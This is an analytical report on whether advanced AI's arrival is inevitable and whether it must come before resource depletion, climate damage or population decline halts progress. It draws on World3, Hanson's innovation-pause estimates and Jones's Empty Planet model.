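# Is AI development inevitable, and must it come before resources run out?

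## The argument and its assumptions

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all the work people do, including scientific research. Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build it. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) loosely defines AGI as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. Superintelligence usually means systems well beyond the human level. This report uses "advanced AI" for both AGI and superintelligence because the arguments about timing are much the same for either.

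Two opinions about the timing of advanced AI recur in public debate. One is that people should build it soon, because dwindling fuels and ores, environmental deterioration or shrinking populations may end industrial society first. The other is that advanced AI is coming whatever anyone does, so people can only decide whether to speed it up. Some people hold both opinions, although in their plain forms the two contradict each other.

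### Collapse and hazard rates

Collapse means the loss of industrial society across most of the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Civilizational collapse* defines it more widely, as a drastic and prolonged fall in population, or in political, economic or social complexity, across essentially the whole world. Under either definition, some people survive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extinction would need some further cause, because human populations live far apart and differ in how much they depend on infrastructure. A collapse is permanent if industrial society never returns. The philosopher Toby Ord counts an unrecoverable collapse among the three main types of existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential).

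A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Small rates add up. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a monthly example: a hazard of 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year, and the probability that the event happens at some point in that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The figure falls a little short of 12 because the later months count only if the earlier ones have passed safely. By the same formula, a permanent collapse with a hazard of 0.1 percent a year would have about a 5 percent chance of happening within fifty years. (The 0.1 percent is an illustration and not an estimate.)

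Risk that builds up like this, for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, is called state risk. Transition risk is the one-off risk of leaving that condition, in this case by launching advanced AI. Delay therefore increases state risk but does not in itself increase transition risk, which may fall if researchers use the time to make the launch safer.

### The six assumptions

Anyone who holds both that advanced AI must come soon and that its arrival is inevitable relies on six assumptions:

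1. A limit will halt progress. Resource depletion, environmental damage or population decline will stop technological development, either gradually or through a collapse.
2. The halt would be permanent. Later generations would not recover and try again.
3. Advanced AI can arrive first, before the limit takes effect.
4. Advanced AI would ease the limit, for instance by finding substitutes for scarce materials or by doing the work of missing people.
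5. The added danger of hurrying is worth accepting.
6. Nobody could choose otherwise. Governments, companies and researchers are unable to refrain from building it.

Together, the first two assumptions imply that people have only a limited period in which to build advanced AI. If the halt turned out to be temporary, hurrying would only make AI arrive sooner. If AI could not arrive before the limit, the effort would be wasted. And if AI arrived but did nothing to ease the limit, the halt would come anyway.

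The argument can have force even if none of these assumptions is certain. Someone who puts the chance of a permanent halt at one in twenty could still favor hurrying if hurrying added very little danger. The fifth assumption requires weighing the probabilities in the first four against the risk from AI itself. It is partly a value judgment, because it depends on whose lives and which futures count.

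Writers rarely make the whole argument, and most defend only one or two parts of it. The economist Robin Hanson argues that falling populations would halt innovation. The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in the 1960s that a species gets only one chance at high technology, because its first attempt uses up the best fuels and ores. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same possibility in *Existential Risks* (2002), but added that surviving records could make a second attempt easier. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, would rather bet on AI to solve the climate problem than on restraint.

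Bostrom has since defended the fourth and fifth assumptions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that advanced AI could remove or reduce many other dangers, and compares launching it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The illness mainly represents the deaths from disease and old age that people now alive face without better medicine. Bostrom's case for accepting high risk would therefore hold even if industrial society could last forever, so it does not support the idea of a closing window. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs state risk against transition risk more directly and was surprised at how easily accepting an AI risk of a few percent could be rational. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes instead that the other dangers, including resource exhaustion, are too small to justify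 speeding AI up. Both sides accept the same structure of trade-off and disagree largely about the numbers.

### An essay that joins most of them

Nearly all of the argument appears in *The Narrow Window*, an essay David Veksler published in April 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. The essay also circulated on r/singularity, a Reddit forum for people who expect rapid AI progress.

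The essay describes three nested windows. The universe will offer suitable stars for some ten billion years, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion. Both periods are too long to affect a decision about AI. The argument depends on the third window, which is industrial. In Veksler's account, Britain could industrialize because it had coal within reach of hand tools, and the first steam engines drained the mines that supplied fuel for later engines. Survivors of a collapse would find deeper coal and poorer ores. They would still have books, but they could do little with instructions for refining silicon if their only power came from charcoal and muscle. Chips would be the hardest thing to recover, because the machines that make them also contain them; Veksler labels this last step speculative. A long plateau worries Veksler more than a sudden collapse. Society might continue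 at roughly its present level for two or three centuries, using up its fuels and ores without building a replacement energy system, and lose the ability to build one before anyone noticed.

Veksler argues by analogy with a rocket launch that civilization should move quickly through its dangerous period. The air presses hardest on a rocket about a minute into its flight, at a point engineers call Max-Q, and lingering there would only prolong the strain. Veksler would therefore accelerate the technologies that stop one disaster from setting off another: abundant clean energy, settlements away from Earth, and superintelligence that reliably pursues human aims.

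The analogy works only for state risk, which grows with the time spent in a dangerous situation. Strain multiplied by time is a fair description of a world that spends decades with nuclear weapons and dwindling fuels, but a poor one of a danger that lies in the launch itself. Gan makes this distinction in a model of AI development, in which slowing down adds months of exposure to the models already in use but does not change the hazard that comes with each gain in capability. Veksler concedes part of the difficulty and leaves open whether more computing power for the most capable AI systems would lower or raise the overall danger. Applying the argument to AI requires an answer to that question.

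The essay doesn't make the sixth assumption either. Veksler writes that nothing guarantees survival and urges readers not to slow down, advice that would be pointless if they had no choice. The essay deserves little weight as evidence. LessWrong's automatic screening rejected it under a rule against text that a language model wrote or edited, and Veksler is only 60 percent confident in the claim about linked dangers that the rocket analogy depends on. The essay is useful mainly because it puts the steps of the argument in order.

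### A closing window and a certain arrival

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that advanced AI will arrive anyway and recommend that people hurry, but the recommendation does not follow from the prediction. *On Inevitability* (2026) gives the example that everyone will die some day, yet nobody takes that as a reason to die today.

The two claims conflict if the reason to hurry is that the chance to build advanced AI could be lost. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of permanent collapse is 0.1 percent a year, and that advanced AI is fifty years away at a relaxed pace and twenty at a hurried one. The chance that collapse comes first is then about 5 percent at the relaxed pace and 2 percent at the hurried one. That difference of three percentage points is the whole benefit of beating the deadline. If AI is certain to arrive at any pace,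 both chances must be zero and the benefit disappears. Someone who believes AI is certain to arrive may still want it sooner, for example to get medical cures earlier, but that is a different argument and would justify different sacrifices.

The contradiction disappears if inevitability is conditional, meaning that people will develop a technology if technological civilization continues. The best-known version of this claim is the Technological Completion Conjecture, from Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The reasoning is that general knowledge and instruments keep improving, so a neglected line of research becomes easier until even a tiny effort succeeds. Bostrom observes that someone can accept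 the conjecture and still doubt that these efforts will continue. People who believe the window is closing take this position, since they think AI will come if civilization lasts but that civilization may not last.

To be consistent, the argument must first give up the claim that AI will certainly bring about a transformation. Fisher and Severini distinguish strong "transformationalists", who claim this certainty, from weak ones, who do not. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asserted in 1983 that a transformation by superhuman machines was inevitable, and thought the technical route to it unimportant. Bostrom argued that the outcome depends on two conditions, that development continues and that superintelligence is feasible, and judged both likely but not guaranteed.

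The conjecture also contains no dates. It is equally compatible with advanced AI in 2030 and in 2300, whereas the argument from a closing window is entirely about which of two events comes first. Nor does the conjecture establish that people have no choice. Bostrom names two ways it could be false. A capability might be too difficult to reach with any amount of effort, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even while research continues. A lasting ban on advanced AI would be an example of the second. The conjecture assumes, without proof, that no such ban will last forever.

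Recommending haste raises a further difficulty, because if effort can bring the date forward, withholding effort should be able to push it back. A defender can reply that the fastest developer sets the date. One company can bring advanced AI forward, but if it stops while a close rival carries on, the delay will be very small. This reply is sound, but it supports only a modest version of the sixth assumption, that no single developer could prevent the outcome. It does not cover what would happen if the leading developers all slowed down together.

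### Four things that may be fixed

When people call the future of AI fixed, they may be talking about whether advanced AI will arrive, when it will arrive, what form it will take, or who will build it. A person can consistently believe that some of these are fixed and others are not.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, holds that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and it proposes a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). To make the date explicit, *On Inevitability* suggests the term "n-inevitable" for something that is bound to happen within n years. Without a number, "inevitable" covers the whole future, in which almost anything will happen.

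The form AI takes is a separate question. Barnett and colleagues expect systems that fully replace workers to prevail over tools that assist them, though they allow that delay may be possible. Bostrom's conjecture leaves more open, since obtaining a capability does not determine how people will use it, or whether they will use it at all. On who builds AI, Garrison Lovely's *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025) reports a common argument inside AI companies that if they do not build it, someone less responsible will. This argument assumes that AI will arrive and that only its builder is undecided. It could justify a company in wanting to be first, but it gives no reason to want the whole field to move faster.

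Public debate often confuses these meanings. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that industry witnesses in US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 frequently treated its development as unavoidable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study attributes the remark to a belief in inevitability, but it could equally be a prediction about politics. A pause concerns when AI is developed, so AI's eventual arrival would not show that a pause is impossible.

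*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a related habit in essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who head OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies. Altman's essay moves from melting sand to making chips to creating AI, which makes a long series of decisions look like a natural process. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan likewise treats inevitability as a story that technology leaders promote. Such criticism is a reason to ask these executives for evidence, but it cannot show that they are wrong, because a belief that is convenient for them may also be true.

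### The order of the tests

The first of six questions to test is whether any limit will halt progress, starting with depletion and environmental damage and then population decline. The second is whether advanced AI will arrive before its own inputs, such as electricity and metals, run short. The third is whether a collapse would permanently end the chance of developing advanced AI. This question depends on the second because a collapse long after AI arrives could not prevent it. The fourth is how AI would affect the limits themselves, and the fifth is how much danger from AI could be justified by the limited time left to develop it. The sixth is whether AI's arrival is fixed, which comes last because the answer determines whether anyone can act on the other five.

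## When depletion or environmental damage could halt progress

A resource limit matters to the timing of AI only if it has at least a rough date. Estimates for a metal or a fuel usually start with its reserves, the part of the deposits that companies can extract at a profit with current technology. Dividing the reserves by one year's use gives how many years they would last if use stayed level. But use of most materials has grown, and growth brings the date closer.

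### How to date exhaustion

Call the reserves R, this year's use P and the yearly growth in use g. After t years, use has risen to P·e^(gt) a year, and total use over T years comes to P(e^(gT) − 1)/g. The reserves run out when that total equals R. Solving for T gives

T = ln(1 + gR/P) / g

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reserves equal 50 years of present use and use grows by 2 percent a year. Then gR/P is 1, the logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, and T is about 35 years. Growth has removed 15 of the 50 years. Finding more helps less than one might expect. Twice the reserves would last 55 years, and ten times the reserves would last 120 years instead of 500.

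Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, applied this formula to nineteen metals and fuels. Known chromium reserves would have lasted 420 years at the 1970 rate of use, but only 95 years if use grew by 2.6 percent a year. Reserves five times larger would have lasted 154 years at the same growth rate. Ayres (2005), in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution*, similarly calculated that known and expected natural gas deposits would last a century at a constant rate of use, but 46 years if use grew by 3 percent a year.

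The result depends as much on future demand as on geology. If use in the first example fell by 2 percent a year, the reserves would never run out, because total future use would equal 50 years of use at the present rate. Anyone who predicts when oil or coal will run out is therefore also predicting whether countries will replace it.

### Why the dates keep moving

According to the formula, counting from 1970, known reserves of gold would run out in 1979, petroleum in 1990 and copper in 1991. The world still produces all three. Reserves grow because companies look for new deposits when they expect to need them, higher prices make poorer ore worth mining, and better equipment lowers the cost of extraction.

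Oil shows how large the effect can be. The 1972 table listed reserves of 455 billion barrels. Ayres gives 723 billion for the early 1980s and about 1,000 billion for late 1997, even though the world burned about 355 billion barrels in between. Some of this growth was not real. In 1988 and 1989, four Persian Gulf countries and Venezuela raised their estimates by 277 billion barrels without reporting any new fields, possibly to gain influence within the oil exporters' cartel, OPEC. That revision is as large as the net increase from the early 1980s to 1997. Even so, producers must have added hundreds of billions of barrels to replace what people burned.

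Ayres did not expect this to last. The geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted in 1962 that US oil output would peak in 1969, and it peaked in 1970. Ayres applied Hubbert's method to the world and expected a global peak near or soon after 2010. World output instead rose well above its 2010 level, and US output passed its old peak in 2018, after drillers learned to extract oil from shale. The oil shock of 2026 had a different cause. Wiley Industry News (2026) attributes it mainly to the war with Iran and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

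Scarcity usually appears as a rising price long before a deposit is empty. Meadows and colleagues modeled this for a metal like chromium. At first, better mining technology keeps the price low even as ore quality falls. Later, the cost of finding and processing ore rises faster than technology can reduce it, so buyers use less and switch to other metals. In their model, mining practically stops after 125 years, with about 5 percent of the original supply still in the ground. Use follows a bell-shaped curve, which gives the economy decades to adjust.

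Recycling extends the supply further, but it cannot support endless growth. In the chromium example, demand would have exceeded supply after 235 years even with perfect recycling from 1970 onward. A society whose use had leveled off could rely on recycled metal for far longer.

### What has no substitute

Some economists have treated substitution for natural resources as almost unlimited. Robert Solow argued that man-made capital could in principle replace all natural capital except unique places such as the Grand Canyon. At the other extreme, Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly argued from the second law of thermodynamics that civilization depends on a finite stock of concentrated fuels and ores.

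Ayres, a physicist, rejects both positions. The second law of thermodynamics allows a scarce metal to be recycled repeatedly as long as energy keeps arriving, and the sunlight reaching Earth carries thousands of times more energy than the world economy uses. But Solow's equations measure everything in money and leave out the physical properties of materials. To test Solow's view, Ayres asks whether people could learn within 200 years to make a barren planet habitable with only sunlight, water and ordinary rock. Ayres answers no, mainly because plants supply both oxygen and food, and nobody can build a replacement for them on a planetary scale.

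Phosphorus is the clearest case, because all living things need it to process energy and no other element can take its place. Fertilizer phosphorus soon becomes locked in insoluble compounds in the soil. Ayres thought phosphorus ore would probably last a couple of hundred years with reasonable care, and suggested engineering organisms that could recover phosphorus from soil.

Aluminum can substitute for copper, but it conducts electricity only 60 percent as well, so motors wound with it would be larger, heavier and less efficient. Ayres also warns of a "mineralogical barrier" between copper ore, which averages about 0.9 percent metal, and ordinary crustal rock, which contains about 0.006 percent, with the copper atoms scattered through other minerals. Once the true ores are gone, the energy needed to produce each ton of metal could rise by a factor of hundreds or thousands. For lead, it would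 rise from about 10 gigajoules a ton to 400,000.

The argument depends on there being little material of intermediate quality between ores and ordinary rock. Ayres concedes that most geologists regard this as speculation. Some of Ayres's other technical judgments have proved wrong. Ayres doubted that batteries would improve much on the nickel-metal-hydride type, but lithium-ion batteries have since overtaken it. Ayres also wrote that no known chemical process turns carbon dioxide into hydrocarbons, but chemists have made methane that way for more than a century. The argument is more convincing about elements than about devices, because no invention will remove the body's need for phosphorus.

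Depletion could halt AI development if it took away something people cannot do without, rather than just making a material more expensive. Costlier copper would raise the price of electrical equipment and slow investment, but it would not end research. Failing harvests could, but Ayres himself estimates that the phosphorus ore used to make fertilizer will last until about 2200.

### How World3 produces a collapse

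Depletion is more threatening if several limits act together, because efforts to escape one may bring the next closer. World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, represents this possibility. It tracks a few large global stocks from 1900 to 2100: population, capital such as factories and machines, farmland, nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution. Births, investment and other yearly flows add to these stocks, and deaths, wear and extraction reduce them.

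Two feedback loops drive growth. A larger population has more children, and more industrial capital yields more output, part of which becomes new capital. Other loops restrain growth. Less food per person raises the death rate, and pollution harms health and harvests.

In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in values or policy, the rising cost of extracting resources halts growth. As resources dwindle, industry must spend more of its capital to obtain each ton, leaving less to invest. Eventually investment no longer covers the wear on existing machines, and the industrial base shrinks. Farming and health services depend on industry for fertilizer, energy and equipment, so they decline too. Population keeps rising for a time, then falls as food and medical care run short.

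Output overshoots because the consequences of growth arrive late. A newborn takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and some pollutants take up to twenty years to cause visible illness. Meadows and colleagues compare this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, which is safe only at low speed. By the time the shortage is obvious, population and capital have grown beyond what the remaining resources can support.

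The standard run assumes that in 1970 the world had enough resources left for 250 years at that year's rate of use. By the formula above, if use grew by 4 percent a year, they would run out in about sixty years. In the model, output starts to fall earlier because costs rise before the resources are gone. According to EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia, industrial output per person peaks in 2015 in this run, and population peaks in 2030.

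The team then relaxed the limits in turn:

- With twice the resources, pollution ended growth.
- Nuclear power and extensive recycling removed the resource shortage, but pollution still ended growth.
- When the team also cut pollution per unit of output by three quarters, growth ended in a food shortage.
- Doubling farm yields on top of this brought pollution back, because industry grew until it outran the controls.
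- Adding voluntary birth control as well led to soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution together, before 2100.

These results occur because each improvement is a single step, such as a doubling or a fourfold cut, while population and capital continue to compound. Compound growth eventually exceeds the gain from any single step if it lasts long enough. Meadows and colleagues state openly that they assume nobody deliberately limits growth. In a later version of the model, the "comprehensive technology" scenario has technology improving by 4 percent a year, and output and welfare still decline but do not collapse. The dispute between the model's defenders and its critics is therefore mostly about whether technology can improve continuously, and how fast. Economists such as Solow added that rising prices would bring about the improvements, and objected that World3 has no price mechanism.

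### The charge that the book predicted collapse by the 1990s

*The Limits to Growth* concluded that growth would reach its limits within a hundred years if trends at the time continued unchanged. In its standard run, growth continues into the twenty-first century, and the book states that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction". Critics often dismiss the book by claiming that it predicted exhaustion or collapse by the 1980s or 1990s, but it contains no such forecast.

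Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, traces the charge to a 1972 review that gave 1990 as the date of depletion. Later critics repeated it, as did the United Nations Environment Programme in 2002. It probably came from the table of reserves, which listed 20 years for petroleum and 21 for copper. Those figures allowed for no new discoveries. With reserves five times as large, the same table gave 50 years for petroleum and 48 for copper.

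The critics had some excuse. *The Limits to Growth* calls the result of the formula the "probable lifetime" of a resource, and states that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth. Its introduction opens with a warning from U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, that the world had perhaps ten years to bring its problems under control. The book also states that without major change, growth would "certainly stop within the next century". That forecast runs to about 2072, so it cannot yet be judged.

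### Two tests against later data

Herrington compared data available in 2019 with four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3: business as usual, business as usual with twice the resources, comprehensive technology, and a "stabilized world" in which people deliberately limit industrial output. The comparison covered ten variables, including population, food, industrial output and pollution. For each one, Herrington measured the gap between the model and the latest data, the gap between their recent rates of change, and the typical gap over the whole period. Because global data are poor, Herrington accepted gaps of up to 20 percent in level and 50 percent in rate of change.

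Comprehensive technology was the closest fit, or tied for closest, on seven variables, doubled resources on six, business as usual on four, and the stabilized world on three. Two variables fitted no scenario. In both leading scenarios, growth stops within about a decade according to the paper, or within two decades according to Herrington's summary for a general audience, the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). Of the two, only doubled resources ends in collapse, and Herrington calls the evidence on collapse inconclusive.

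The data could hardly have settled the matter, because the two leading scenarios do not separate much before 2020. A close match to earlier years shows mainly that World3 reproduces the period of growth. Even the stabilized world scenario, which assumed policies starting in 2002 that no government adopted, stayed fairly close to the data on most measures. The comparison also could not test the size of the resource stock, which distinguishes two of the scenarios, because Herrington compared only the fraction remaining, and that follows the same curve in both. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) had already noted that the model's assumptions about resources and pollution are hard to check against available data.

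Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, went further and changed the model to fit the data. For each of 35 parameters, they tried a range of values and kept the one that brought the model closest to eight series of real data, repeating the process until the fit stopped improving. The final version's overall error was 18 percent lower than that of business as usual. In this version, resource depletion causes a collapse that begins between 2024 and 2030.

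That date deserves little confidence, and Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the timing of the peak. The fit is better overall but worse for food, resources and human welfare, and the error for welfare doubles. One fitted value puts 102 percent of working-age people in the labor force. In the model, pollution now takes 116 years to have its effect, up from 20.

The treatment of resources is a more basic weakness, because resource depletion causes the collapse. Nebel and colleagues used fossil fuel consumption as their measure, which shows how fast people are using a stock but not how much is left. When they restarted the search with twice the original resources, it settled on a larger stock and fitted the data slightly better than a search from the original figure. The data therefore do not determine the size of the stock, which sets the date of the collapse.

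Events so far do not support an early peak. The recalibrated model puts the peak in industrial output at about the time of the study. But SUFE's *New Report Tracks Advances and Gaps in Industry-Related SDG 9 Targets*, a university newsletter, cites a 2025 progress report in which manufacturing output per person reached a record $1,936, at 2015 prices. World industrial production rose by a further 0.5 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Gweder and Silungwe's *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1* (2026), written for the International Monetary Fund. In China, it grew by 5.3 percent in the first nine months of the year, according to Xinhua's *China's industrial growth gains momentum in first three quarters* (2026). The standard run's peak year, 2015, clearly passed without a fall in output. The newer range for the peak, 2024 to 2030, has not ended, so these figures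 weaken that prediction but do not refute it.

Nebel and colleagues also cite declines in human development after 2019 and in education after 2021 as signs of a turning point. The Covid-19 pandemic is a simpler explanation, and they acknowledge that World3 cannot reproduce such short-term events.

World3 has no variable for research, so even a correct date for collapse would not show when technological progress would end. In Herrington's summary, "collapse" means only that later generations would be significantly worse off, which is much milder than the loss of industrial society. Both the original team and Nebel and colleagues hold that the model is valid only until growth stops, because people would change their behavior in a decline. It therefore cannot show how far output would fall or whether it would recover.

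### Climate and ecological damage

Several people who have worked with World3 now consider pollution a greater danger than depletion. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, has accepted that fossil fuels proved more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and expects greenhouse gases to end growth instead. If he is right, plentiful fuel won't prevent this, because burning more of it makes the damage worse.

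World3 is a poor guide to when this might happen. It combines all persistent pollutants into one stock and has no temperatures, sea levels or separate regions. Meadows and colleagues had very little data on how pollution affects life expectancy, so they estimated that ten times the 1970 level would do almost no harm and a hundred times would do a great deal. In the recalibrated model, pollution peaks near the end of the century, about fifty years later than in the business-as-usual scenario. That shift may come from using carbon dioxide in the air to represent all pollutants.

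Nebel and colleagues note that climate change already has measurable effects on industry. Emissions are still rising, by 380 million tonnes in 2025 according to the Club of Rome, but the comprehensive technology scenario requires pollution emissions to be 48 percent below their 2000 level by 2040.

Heavy environmental damage could delay progress without halting it. If climate change permanently lowered world output by a fifth, in an economy that otherwise grew by 2 percent a year, output would be about eleven years behind where it would have been. A loss of half would put it about 35 years behind. Either would be a catastrophe for many people, especially in poor countries, but research would continue, with a delay, as long as the economy kept growing. Progress would end only if the damage also permanently reduced growth to zero or below.

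Depletion or environmental damage would stop research and chip-making only if food, electricity or trade failed in every region able to do the work, and for long enough that skills and equipment disappeared. Lost income alone would not be enough. Chip-making is more fragile than research because it depends on a few factories and on suppliers in many countries. Losing one major center could delay new chips by years. Research needs less equipment and can move more easily.

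Food shortages that lead to war are the most plausible cause of a complete halt. Ayres points out that farming has no industrial replacement. Harvests could fail in several large producing regions at once, governments could stop exporting grain, and the shortages could set off conflicts that destroy far more than the weather did. World3 leaves out wars and epidemics, so it can't be used to estimate the chance of this. The timing can't be predicted either. The risk in any given year probably rises as damage accumulates, but any number for it would be largely guesswork.

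People close to the original project have since forecast less abrupt declines. In 2012 Randers predicted stagnating consumption around mid-century, followed by decline without collapse. Earth4All, a newer model made for the book's fiftieth anniversary, has a scenario called "Too Little Too Late" in which climate damage and social tension increase and well-being slowly falls. Both forecasts are closer to the long plateau that worries Veksler than to a sudden collapse. A slow decline sets no clear deadline for AI, but it could reduce the money and political stability that research needs.

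The table combines these findings. Its dates and confidence levels are judgments based on the evidence above, and "low" confidence means the date could easily be wrong by decades.

| Limit | Plausible date | Confidence in the date | Effect on progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion of copper and other scarce ores | No fixed date; costs may rise within decades | Low | Slows it |
| Peak in oil and gas output | Within decades, sooner if demand falls first | Low | Slows it if replacements are late |
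| Exhaustion of phosphorus ore | About 2200 | Low | Slows it; could stop it if nobody learns to recover phosphorus |
| General resource crisis, as in the recalibrated World3 | 2024 to 2030 | Very low | Stops growth in output; effect on research unknown |
| Heavy climate damage | Already under way and likely to worsen this century | High | Slows it |
| Collapse caused by climate or ecological damage | No date; a hazard that probably rises with the damage | Very low | Stops it |

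## When population decline could halt progress

Falling birth rates could end technological progress even without a shortage or disaster. *Humanity was hitting a wall before AI came* (Smith, 2026) describes an early stage of this in Japan, which had four or five people of working age for every person over 65 in the 1990s and only two by 2023. Robin Hanson has estimated how much more innovation the world can expect before a shrinking population nearly stops it.

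### Hanson's innovation pause

In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes two opposing forces on innovation. Inventors take the easiest and most valuable ideas first, leaving harder ones for later. But a richer world with better tools can pursue harder ideas. Growth has been roughly exponential for a long time, apart from a few rare jumps, so Hanson infers that the two forces roughly cancel. They would no longer cancel in a shrinking economy, because the easy ideas would already be taken while the means to pursue harder ones shrank. An economy at half its peak size would produce at most half as many innovations a year as it did at the peak.

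Hanson also expects shrinking markets to undo economies of scale. Companies in a growing market accept high fixed costs to make each unit cheaply. With fewer customers every year, they would accept higher unit costs to keep fixed costs low, and would patch complex old systems instead of replacing them. Chip-making looks especially vulnerable because its factories are so expensive. Hanson concedes that each person would inherit more buildings and machines and face less congestion.

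A reader objected that this describes slower innovation, not a halt. Hanson's argument for a halt is that if output keeps halving at regular intervals forever, total future output is finite, and so is the innovation that comes with it. Some technologies would then never be developed.

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson converts that finite total into years of ordinary growth. Suppose the economy has an output of Y a year when growth suddenly gives way to decline. If output then halves every H years, its total over the whole future is Y·H/ln 2. If it had instead kept doubling every D years, its total over T years would have been Y·D(2^(T/D) − 1)/ln 2. The two totals are equal when 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, which gives

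T = D log₂(1 + H/D)

Hanson uses a doubling time of 23.9 years, about the world average since 1980, and puts the start of decline 30 years ahead. Population is a proxy for output, so H depends on fertility, the average number of children per woman. At the replacement rate, about 2.1 in rich countries, each generation is as large as the last. At half that rate, population halves in one 30-year generation.

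| Halving time H (years) | Fertility that would produce it | Years' worth of innovation after the peak | Total, including 30 years before the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.05 | 28 | 58 |
| 60 | 1.48 | 43 | 73 |
| 120 | 1.77 | 62 | 92 |

Hanson pairs the 120-year halving time with a fertility of 1.68, which is correct only if the replacement rate is 2.0. The other two rows assume 2.1. With a replacement rate of 2.1, a fertility of 1.68 gives a halving time of about 93 years and a total of 85. The correction makes little difference to the argument.

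The totals are amounts of innovation, not dates. In the middle row, if advanced AI is 50 years away at the usual pace of innovation, it would arrive after about 62 years, because the last part of the work would happen during the decline. A technology 80 years away at the usual pace would never arrive during the decline. The model therefore implies that the decline would modestly delay technologies that are fairly close and completely block those that are far off.

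Hanson calls the halt a pause and expects innovation to resume well after fertility rises again, plausibly many centuries later. His claim is therefore weaker than the argument's second assumption, that the halt would be permanent. A pause would permanently end the chance of advanced AI only if something else destroyed industrial society in the meantime.

### Jones's Empty Planet

The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion from a standard model of growth in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2020). Let A be the stock of knowledge and N the population. In the simplest version, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the number of people:

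(dA/dt)/A = αN

Here α (alpha) is a constant that measures how good people are at finding ideas. Population shrinks at a constant rate η (eta), so if knowledge grows at a rate g today, it will grow at g·e^(−ηt) after t years. Those rates add up to g/η over the whole future. Knowledge therefore approaches a ceiling A\*, which is related to today's level A₀ by

A\*/A₀ = e^(g/η)

If g is 2 percent and η is 1 percent, the ceiling is e², or about 7.4 times today's level. If income per person grows in proportion to knowledge, as Jones assumes in the example, it rises by the same multiple and then levels off while the population continues to shrink. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

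The ceiling is much lower if ideas become harder to find. The growth of knowledge is then

(dA/dt)/A = αN^λ·A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra people add to research. At 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, and below 1 some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. The ceiling becomes

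A\*/A₀ = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

With λ = 1, β = 3 and the same rates as before, the expression in brackets is 7. Its cube root is about 1.9, so knowledge would never double. Jones takes β = 3 from case studies of research productivity. Elsewhere in the paper he uses 1.25, which would raise the ceiling to about 2.7 times today's level.

When λ is 1, a population that shrinks by 1 percent a year does as much research over its entire future as today's population would do in 100 years. The multiples of 7.4 and 1.9 are two estimates of what that research would achieve. In the pessimistic case, growth would fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent within 50 years even if the population stayed constant, and to about 0.4 percent with the shrinking population, so most of the early slowdown doesn't come from population decline.

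The timing of AI depends on how much research remains. If advanced AI needed 50 more years of research at today's scale, a population that began shrinking by 1 percent a year now would finish the work in about 69 years. If it needed more than a century of such research, the population would never finish.

Jones leaves physical capital, such as machines and buildings, out of the model and argues that including it would not change the result much. Capital per person could keep rising only if population fell faster than capital wore out. Capital typically loses 3 to 5 percent or more of its value a year, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent at most.

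### Does innovation depend on the size of the economy?

Evidence from individual countries does not fit a simple link between population and innovation. In *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026) found in seven decades of data that places with lower birth rates had more labor-saving patents and faster productivity growth. They argue that a shortage of young workers gives companies reason to automate. To separate the effects of age and population size, they used differences between countries in military and civilian deaths during the Second World War. The loss of young people, rather than total population, accounted for the results.

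The study is good evidence against the idea that a country stops innovating once births fall, but weaker evidence about the whole world. A country with few children can import ideas and equipment from countries that are still growing, but the world as a whole has no outside source of either. The study also covers a period in which world population more than doubled. According to an MIT summary of the findings, technology and investment may respond differently in future decades.

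Research could also continue at full scale for a long time if a larger share of people did it. Suppose one person in a thousand works in research and the share could rise to one in a hundred. That tenfold increase would offset about 230 years of population decline at 1 percent a year. In Jones's pessimistic case, it would raise the maximum level of knowledge only from 1.9 to about 2.8 times today's level. But it would more than triple the total amount of research, which matters more if the aim is a particular technology such as advanced AI. Such an increase would require much wider access to higher education, and societies with many retired people to support might not pay for it.

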